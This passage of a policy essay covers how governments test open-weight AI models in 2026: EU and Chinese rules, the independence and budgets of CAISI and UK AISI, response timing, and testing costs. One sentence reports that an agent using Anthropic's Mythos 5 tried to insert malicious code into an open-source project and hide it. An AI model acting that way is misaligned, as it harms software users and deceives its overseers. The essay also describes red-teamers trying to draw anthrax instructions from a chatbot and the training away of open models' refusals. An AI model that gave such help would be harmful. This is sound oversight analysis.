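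The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not the weights are open.

Many open-weight models do not qualify for the exemption. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission excluded licences that restrict who may use a model or for what purpose. Meta's Llama licences, for instance, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. GLM-5.3's licence may also not qualify, because it requires some large hosts to pass a security review by Z.ai first.

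Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model through an API or to its source code. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with turnover below €500 million could owe at most €15 million.

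The AI Office can download an open model's weights like anyone else, so its power to demand information is more useful than its power to test. For example, only DeepSeek can say whether training V4 Pro took more than 10^25 operations, the threshold above which the law presumes a systemic risk.

The Commission could struggle to get answers from developers abroad. The Act treats offering a model for direct download as putting it on the EU market, so it can apply to a Chinese company that publishes weights on Hugging Face. But if the company has no office or assets in Europe, the Commission may be unable to collect a fine. A developer that claims the exemption also doesn't need an EU representative, so the Commission may have nobody local to contact when it wants to check the claim. A company such as Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe, has more reason to reply.

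Withdrawal orders have the same weakness, because the AI Act directs them at the developer, who can't recall downloaded copies. A government would need a different legal basis to make platforms remove their copies.

Developers must notify the Commission when a model is going to cross the compute threshold, so the Commission can learn of some models before they are finished. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also agreed to give the AI Office a safety report around the time of release. OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were on the first list of signatories, published in August 2025. Meta had refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. The Commission is therefore likely to have the poorest early information about the developers that publish the strongest open models.

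### China's control of services and weights

Chinese regulators have so far checked public services more closely than model weights. Under rules from August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if its service could influence public opinion. The rules do not cover development work unless the company offers the result to the public in China, so a developer that only uploaded weights to a foreign platform might fall outside them. However, the major developers also run chatbots in China and need approval for those.

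TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, explained how to do the assessment in 2024 guidance that later became the basis of a national standard. Among other things, the provider must have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. At least 90% of its answers to a sample from a larger set of questions must be acceptable. These tests mostly concern content, including political content. A service could pass them all and still run on a model that is very good at hacking. Anyone who downloaded the weights could also train the model to stop refusing.

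TC260 deals more directly with open models in its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, revised in September 2025. It warns that flaws in an open model can spread to products built on it, and that criminals can adapt such models. But the framework is guidance and creates no right to inspect weights before a developer publishes them.

The Chinese government has not settled how much openness it wants. It has encouraged open-source AI as a way to spread Chinese technology, yet in October 2026 two ministries proposed export licences for the weights of very capable models and a ban on exporting AI with powerful hacking abilities. Licensing would give officials a reason to examine a model before foreigners can download it, which the registration system does not. To apply the ban consistently, officials would also have to test models for hacking ability, much as the White House intends to do with closed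 American models.

### How independent the testers are

All the CAISI reports on open models described earlier are about Chinese models. This is reasonable, because the strongest open models of 2026 came from China and the AI Action Plan told CAISI to study Chinese models. In its first DeepSeek evaluation, NIST also cited the rapid rise in global use of Chinese models. But a programme that closely examines only foreign models can't show whether a weakness is typical of Chinese developers or of open models in general. CAISI helped address this by including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss in the DeepSeek evaluation, but a fixed rule would help more, such as testing every open model near the top of a capability index, wherever it comes from. If Meta publishes Muse Spark 1.2 and it ranks that high, a CAISI report on it as thorough as the one on GLM-5.2 would be good evidence that politics doesn't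 decide which models CAISI examines.

American testers face political pressure from more than one side. The Commerce Secretary presented the first DeepSeek results as a victory for American AI. Two House committees want Chinese models out of federal systems and would welcome results that made those models look dangerous. Nvidia and other companies have lobbied against restrictions on open models and would benefit if Chinese models looked harmless. CAISI chooses its benchmarks before seeing the results, which protects it somewhat from both sides. The White House framework has no comparable protection that outsiders can see, and because officials from several offices take part, it would be hard to say who was responsible for a bad decision.

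Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate their own industry. Such a body could make testing less dependent on who is president. But AI companies would have a large say in safety reviews, and if the leading closed developers dominated the body, they would help write the rules for their open competitors.

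Testers that rely on voluntary access have a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies that grant it. UK AISI has not obviously given in to this pressure. According to MacCarthy, it reported that an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then to hide what it had done. Anthropic's later failure to supply Mythos 5.1 was probably not retaliation, since the White House had made its own request. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that withholds a model at a government's request also finds it convenient to do so, and a legal right of access would remove that doubt.

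CAISI has to keep some test questions private so that developers can't train on them. The June order also classified the tests of hacking ability and the threshold for including a model. Officials share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). There is a case for hiding the tasks, because a detailed test of how to attack important software could help attackers. The case for hiding the definition of a covered model, or the reasons for leaving out open ones, is much weaker. The framework itself is not classified, and a White House official said only that this did not oblige the government to "broadcast" it.

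The people most affected by the review framework know the least about it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Large companies that attended can plan their releases around the rules, while a small developer of open models may not know whether the rules will soon apply to it.

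Results for open models are the easiest to check. ExploitBench is public, and Kimi K3's weights were due out by the end of July. Once the weights are available, a university can repeat the ExploitBench part of the official assessment and also test modified versions of the model. The two institutes produced their assessment together, so it does not count as an independent check. Outsiders cannot repeat the PortBench results because the test is private, but CAISI could let UK AISI run it separately, or publish the questions once it has replaced them.

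CAISI has also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for studying data without the owner having to hand it over. Such software might let an outside researcher test a closed model without seeing the weights, and without the developer seeing the test questions. This could make voluntary access less risky for a company, but it would not give testers the power to require it.

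## The cost of measurement and the speed of response

Access to a closed model helps officials set release policy only if they can act on test results before an open-weight model gains the same abilities. If open models trail closed ones by six months, then once a closed model gains a dangerous ability, officials have six months to find it, choose a response and put it into effect. Testing usually takes a small part of that time, so a bigger testing budget won't make a government fast enough if its decisions are slow.

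### The timing condition

A policy takes effect before the open release only if

w + t + d + i < L

Here w is the wait until the next round of tests, t the time testing takes, d the time to reach a decision, i the time to implement it, and L the lag between closed and open models. If an agency tests every three months, w averages 1.5 months and can reach 3, since a new closed model may appear just after a round.

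The table applies the condition to two processes, with illustrative figures in months. In the ordinary process, officials start deliberating when they see the results and then write new rules. In the other, they have agreed in advance that if a model crosses a threshold they will, for example, ask developers to delay a release or warn the makers of vulnerable software.

| | Ordinary process | Pre-agreed response |
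|---|---|---|
| Average wait for quarterly tests | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Testing | 1 | 1 |
| Decision | 3 | 0.5 |
| Rulemaking or application | 4 | 1 |
| Total with the average wait | 9.5 | 4 |
| Total with the full 3-month wait | 11 | 5.5 |
| Result if the lag is 4 months | 5.5 late, 7 at worst | Nothing to spare, 1.5 late at worst |
| Result if the lag is 8 months | 1.5 late, 3 at worst | 4 to spare, 2.5 at worst |

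More frequent tests would not make the ordinary process fast enough. Even if the agency began testing every closed model on the day it appeared, the remaining steps would take eight months, as long as the longest lag in the table. Testing more often does help the pre-agreed response. With a four-month lag and quarterly tests, that response arrives in time only when the wait for the next test is under a month and a half, which happens about half the time. To be sure of responding in time, the agency would have to test more often than every six weeks.

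Nobody knows the lag in advance, and estimates for 2026 vary with the task and the method. If the lag is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 8 months, the pre-agreed response with quarterly tests is in time in about 90% of cases, while the ordinary process is always late.

An agency can also drop the fixed schedule and test each leading closed model as soon as it comes out. This removes the wait for a scheduled test, so the pre-agreed response is in place 2.5 months after release. If the developer provides the model 30 days before launch, as planned under the voluntary American programme, testing can finish by launch day and the response can be in place six weeks later.

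One month is a realistic figure for testing. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. The UK's AISI published its results on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, according to Start Magazine's *This is how the British government tests chatbots to uncover AI threats*, though AISI may have started testing before the announcement. Deliberation is much slower. President Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to write a purely advisory report on open weights.

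Governments can decide quickly when they want to, but their quick decisions may have little to do with measurement. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a 2026 decision after which a frontier model went offline. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but the results apparently had little influence. The outcome depended more on a contest among officials and business leaders who could influence the president. Agreeing on a response in advance would at least settle which test results matter.

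Timing matters most for restrictions on weights, which achieve little once the model is out. But a late warning to hospitals about unpatched software is still useful, because every hospital that installs the patch becomes safer. An agency that doesn't expect to be ready before the release should therefore focus on defences that still work afterwards.

### The price of running a test

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures how the cost of running benchmarks has changed. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used by the lowest market price at the time, using price data from April 2024 to November 2025. The benchmarks covered difficult science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs. Running the best available model on them cost 3 to 18 times more each year. Over the same period, the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor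 of about 5 to 10 a year.

Both trends can hold because the best models use far more computing to answer each question. If the price per token falls to a fifth while a new model uses 25 times as many tokens, the bill rises fivefold. For a monitoring programme, testing closed models to learn what is coming therefore gets more expensive, while checking whether an open model has reached a known danger level gets cheaper. A frontier run that costs $10,000 today would cost $90,000 in two years at the low end of the range and over $3 million at the high end. The cost of a run at a fixed level of performance would fall from $10,000 to between $100 and $400, for attackers as well as for the monitoring programme.

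These projections are rough because only a few models set a record on each benchmark, so a single expensive one can change the trend considerably. For software repairs, there are so few data that the 90% confidence interval for the price decline includes zero. Gundlach and colleagues also left out newer tests in which models work on their own for a long time, and they think these tests are becoming prohibitively expensive. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on one reasoning test.

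Most tests of open models are still cheap. CAISI's hacking benchmark has 285 challenges, and CAISI allowed up to a million tokens for each, counted by a weighted formula. At the $3.48 per million output tokens that DeepSeek charged, one complete run would cost about $1,000 if every challenge used its full allowance. CAISI ran the model on rented chips and completed only some of the challenges, so its actual bill was different. Testing ten modified versions five times each to estimate the worst case would cost about $50,000.

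Testing at a fixed budget can miss part of a model's improvement. On the science questions, performance at a constant price improved about half as fast as performance with no limit on price. Gundlach and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish what their tests cost. A government would then know how much an attacker would have to spend to get the same result.

### People, laboratories and secure rooms

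Prices for the human side of testing are rarely public, so the dollar amounts here are illustrative. An agency establishes a human baseline by paying people to attempt the tasks it gives to models. An expert would need about 20 hours for AISI's simulated company network. Ten experts at $150 an hour would cost $30,000, but the agency could compare every later model with the same baseline until it retires the task.

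In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at AISI trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. At $5,000 a week each, four specialists would cost $80,000 for a month. With an open-weight model, they can have its refusals trained away at the start and spend most of the month checking whether its answers would actually help someone.

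Laboratory trials are much more expensive because each participant needs supervision, materials and bench space for weeks. At $5,000 a person, the 2026 trial with 153 novices would have cost about $765,000. A trial with a good chance of detecting a doubling in success would need about 640 people and cost $3.2 million.

The cost of secure facilities is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on whether the agency can use a building and computers it already has. Testers need to protect an open model's weights only until the developer publishes them. But if they have trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, they have to keep that version from leaking even after that.

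### Budgets and staff at the two institutes

CAISI has very little money for this work. Congress gave it $10 million for 2026, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter to House appropriations leaders. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers.

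In January, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The administration's 2027 budget request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The money would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats and for analysis of leading Chinese models. The same request would cut NIST's overall budget by more than a quarter, even excluding projects that Congress added itself.

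The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is much larger than CAISI, and its website lists over 100 technical staff. CAISI's annual budget is about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Since CAISI receives roughly $10 million a year, that would put AISI's budget at around $80 million. Start Magazine's figures suggest a ratio of 48 to 1, but they compare the £360 million (about $480 million) that the British government has provided in total with a single year of CAISI's funding.

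CAISI has had leadership turnover as well as money problems. In April 2026 it lost a new director within days of hiring him, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By October the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

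Moving testers closer to the people who decide could shorten the decision stage, which takes up much of the ordinary process. But ABC News reports that CAISI had also stopped publishing its research, and that critics worry officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the AI industry. Unpublished results can still speed up a decision in Washington, but they do not warn other governments or the people who maintain vulnerable software.

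Reorganisation can slow the British response too. Andy Burnham's new government disbanded AISI's parent department in 2026. According to Computer Weekly, Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that setting up a successor would take 12 months, which he equated to three generations of frontier models. AISI may continue testing throughout, but if nobody in the new department has clear authority to act on the results, the response could be delayed by a year, which is longer than any recent estimate of the lag.

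### The burden on small developers

Governments can pass much of the cost of testing on to developers, but the same test is a far greater burden for small projects than for large ones. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs $150,000. That is 0.05% of the cost of a $300 million frontier model and 2.5% of the roughly $6 million in computing that went into Llama 2. For someone who spent $50,000 adapting an existing model, it is three times the cost of the project.

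The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026) examines how to get useful information from these evaluations without holding back innovation. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* summarises the proposal, a three-step framework for judging whether a required evaluation is worth the burden, including computing, development work and disruption to the developer's systems. The first step is to ask whether the evaluation would provide meaningful information. When EU courts review a burdensome measure, they usually also ask whether a lighter one would work as well and whether the burden is reasonable for the aim.

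Irregular sells evaluations and its chief executive co-wrote the paper, so it has a financial interest in how much testing the law requires. The first step is still a useful filter. Testing whether an open model refuses dangerous requests provides little evidence of what someone could do with it after removing the refusals, so a regulator should not make small developers pay for that test to assess the worst case.

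Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models whose risky capabilities approach or match the frontier, partly to avoid burdening other developers. Governments could do the same, and pay for the tests when a small developer unexpectedly produces such a model. Even then, the developer would lose time to the tests and any delay.

### Tiered monitoring

A government can't afford to test every release thoroughly, but it can screen many cheaply and use the results to choose a few for closer study. NTIA recommended training compute as a first filter and listed nine other factors, including versatility, adoption and the kinds of data a model can process. A program can collect several of these factors from a release page, test the model on a short set of hacking and biology questions, and flag any model trained on biological sequences regardless of its score.

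In the second tier, testers remove the flagged models' safeguards, train the models on dangerous tasks, and compare them with the best open and closed models. The third tier covers laboratory trials and other costly studies, which the agency should run only when the results could change a decision.

| Tier | Models or trials per year | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic screening | 1,000 | $200 | $0.2 million |
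| Full tests | 30 | $150,000 | $4.5 million |
| Laboratory trials | 1 | $3.2 million | $3.2 million |

In this illustration, the programme costs $7.9 million a year, excluding permanent staff. Running the full tests on all 1,000 releases would cost $150 million, nearly twice AISI's approximate annual budget, and most of the money would go on models plainly too weak to be dangerous.

An agency needs enough test teams as well as enough money. If a full test occupies one team for a month, each team can test 12 models a year, and 30 models a year would require at least three teams. Developers often release models close together, so an agency with exactly three teams would still have queues. Each week a model spends in a queue adds to the wait in the timing condition.

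Developers could take over some of the second tier, but few do the necessary tests. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviews how developers evaluated open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. It argues that existing practice, designed mostly for closed models, fails to account for the particular risks of open ones, and it proposes "proportional evaluation" approaches to address them. Of the 37 model families reviewed, one fulfilled all four of the approaches labelled PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none.

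Some developers may test more than they disclose, and a small or weak model may not need every test, but those explanations are unlikely to cover most of the 37 families. A government should therefore expect to do or fund most of this testing itself. Thirty-seven families in 16 months is about 28 a year, so 30 full tests a year would cover roughly one model from each new family.

### Using the value of information

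The value of information is how much a test result is expected to improve a decision. If officials would do the same thing whatever the result, even an accurate test has no value for that decision. Agencies can use this measure to decide where a limited budget will do the most good.

Suppose a developer is about to publish a model's weights and officials think there is a 10% chance it is dangerous. Publishing a dangerous model would cause $1,000 million in harm. Holding the model back would prevent the harm but cost users $150 million in lost benefits, whether or not it is dangerous. Without a test, the expected harm from publication is $100 million, which is less than the $150 million lost by holding the model back, so officials should allow publication.

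Now suppose they can use the test from the false-alarm example, which catches 90% of dangerous models and flags 27% of all models, a third of them correctly. The expected harm from a flagged model is then $333 million, so officials should hold it back. Their average loss would be

0.27 × $150 million + 0.01 × $1,000 million = $50.5 million

The first term is the cost of holding back flagged models, and the second is the harm from dangerous models that the test misses. The loss without a test was $100 million, so the test is worth $49.5 million, far more than it would cost even at $1 million.

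If holding the model back cost $400 million instead, the same test alone would be worth nothing, because a flagged model would have an expected harm of $333 million and officials would allow publication whatever the result. But if a second, independent test of the same accuracy also flags the model, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 69%. Its expected harm is then $692 million, so holding it back makes sense. Together, the two tests are worth about $34 million. A cheap first test can therefore be worthwhile even if officials would never act on it alone, because it shows where to use the second one.

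Test results are worth less when they arrive late. If results from the test valued at $49.5 million arrive before publication only half the time, its expected value falls to about $25 million. Making the test perfectly accurate would add about $18 million, while getting the existing test's results in on time in 90% of cases would add about $20 million, so in this example the agency should spend any additional money on speed first.

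The chance of danger and the size of the harm are the hardest inputs to estimate, and for biological weapons nobody can estimate either with confidence. Officials who distrust such numbers can still ask which result would change their decision. By that standard, a worst-case biology test is valuable when a closed model has recently become dangerous and no open model has yet matched it, while another mathematics benchmark on which every leading model scores over 90% is not.

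This calculation can undervalue research that serves more than one decision. A large laboratory trial is usually too slow to affect the release of the model it studies, since open models may have matched that model by the time the results come out. But the trial can show whether models that score high on written biology tests also help people do better in the laboratory. The agency could then use that result for years to interpret the written tests, which are cheaper.

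### Surprises, false alarms and the cost of waiting

Screening will miss some dangerous models, partly because a score on the released version can be misleading. Qwen 3.5 trailed GLM-5.2 on a hacking benchmark until researchers trained it further. Suppose 10 of 1,000 releases are dangerous and the screen catches eight. If the agency spends $3 million on full tests of 20 models chosen at random from the roughly 970 that the screen didn't flag, it has about a 4% chance of testing at least one of the two dangerous models the screen missed.

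Targeted checks are a better use of the money. The agency could re-examine models whose downloads rise unusually fast, models that outside researchers report as dangerous, and older models that have gained better tools. It could also briefly train every promising model further before scoring it. These checks would still miss some surprises, which is a good reason to keep money in reserve for unplanned tests.

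Officials who respond to a single test within two weeks will often respond to a harmless model. The usual protection is a second test, but if that takes another month, the pre-agreed response takes five months on average instead of four. Running both tests at once would avoid the delay, but with 30 models a year and a second automated test at $50,000, the agency would pay for about 22 extra tests a year, or $1.1 million. It would be cheaper to choose a first response that does little damage if the alarm is false, such as privately warning software makers.

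The largest cost of a review may fall on users, so it would not appear in any agency's accounts. On one software test, GLM-5.3 cost about $13 less per solved task than Claude Fable 5. If a review delayed a similar model by a month, and users had to pay closed-model prices for a million solved tasks, they would lose about $13 million, which is more than CAISI's annual budget. The loss would be smaller if users could switch to an older open model, and larger if some had no substitute because their data cannot leave their own servers.

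Such costs are one reason to oppose a general review. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* argues that recent incidents with closed models do not show that every downloadable model should go through "a federal review queue". It points out that a closed developer gives reviewers a defined model in a controlled setting, while an open model is used under different conditions after publication.

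That is a good argument against reviewing every model, and tiered monitoring would exempt almost all of them. It is a weaker argument against testing the few that score near the top. Testers can modify a model before its release to estimate what others might do with it afterwards, and they can test it again later. The agency should still set a time limit for each review and record what users lost because of the delay, since otherwise a slow review will seem harmless.

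### A minimum programme at two budgets

A government could run a basic programme for about $5 million a year, half of what Congress gave CAISI for 2026. For about $30 million, slightly more than the administration's request for 2027, it could also study harm outside the test environment. Both amounts are illustrative.

| Item | Low budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic screening of 1,000 releases | 0.2 | 0.2 |
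| Full tests at $150,000 each | 1.5 (10 models) | 6.0 (40 models) |
| Simultaneous second tests at $50,000 each | None | 2.0 (40 models) |
| Permanent staff at $250,000 each | 3.0 (12 people) | 12.5 (50 people) |
| Laboratory trial with 640 people | None | 3.2 |
| Forensic study of 200 serious intrusions | None | 4.0 |
| Retesting, unplanned tests and secure facilities | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Total | 5.0 | 30.0 |

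With the low budget, the agency should concentrate on hacking, where automated tests are cheap and open models are advancing quickly. It should keep at least two of its ten full tests for closed models, to learn what open ones will soon be able to do. The agency would then have a fair chance of noticing when a leading open model becomes much more capable. It would miss dangerous models that look ordinary until somebody trains them further. It would also have little idea whether a model gives people practical help in a laboratory, and could not tell whether misuse was rising. If several strong models came out in the same month, some would have to wait for testing.

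The high budget would reduce these gaps. Forty full tests would cover most new model families as well as the leading closed models, and the second tests would cut false alarms without adding a month. The forensic study would show how often attackers use open models. The agency would still miss harm that leaves no evidence, open models with no closed predecessor, and dangers nobody thought to test for. Even a trial with 640 people could fail to detect a small increase in the number of novices who can complete a dangerous procedure.

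Neither budget includes an item for agreeing on responses in advance, because that mainly takes the time of lawyers and senior officials. Without such an agreement, even the larger programme could get its test results within a month and then take seven more months to act on them.
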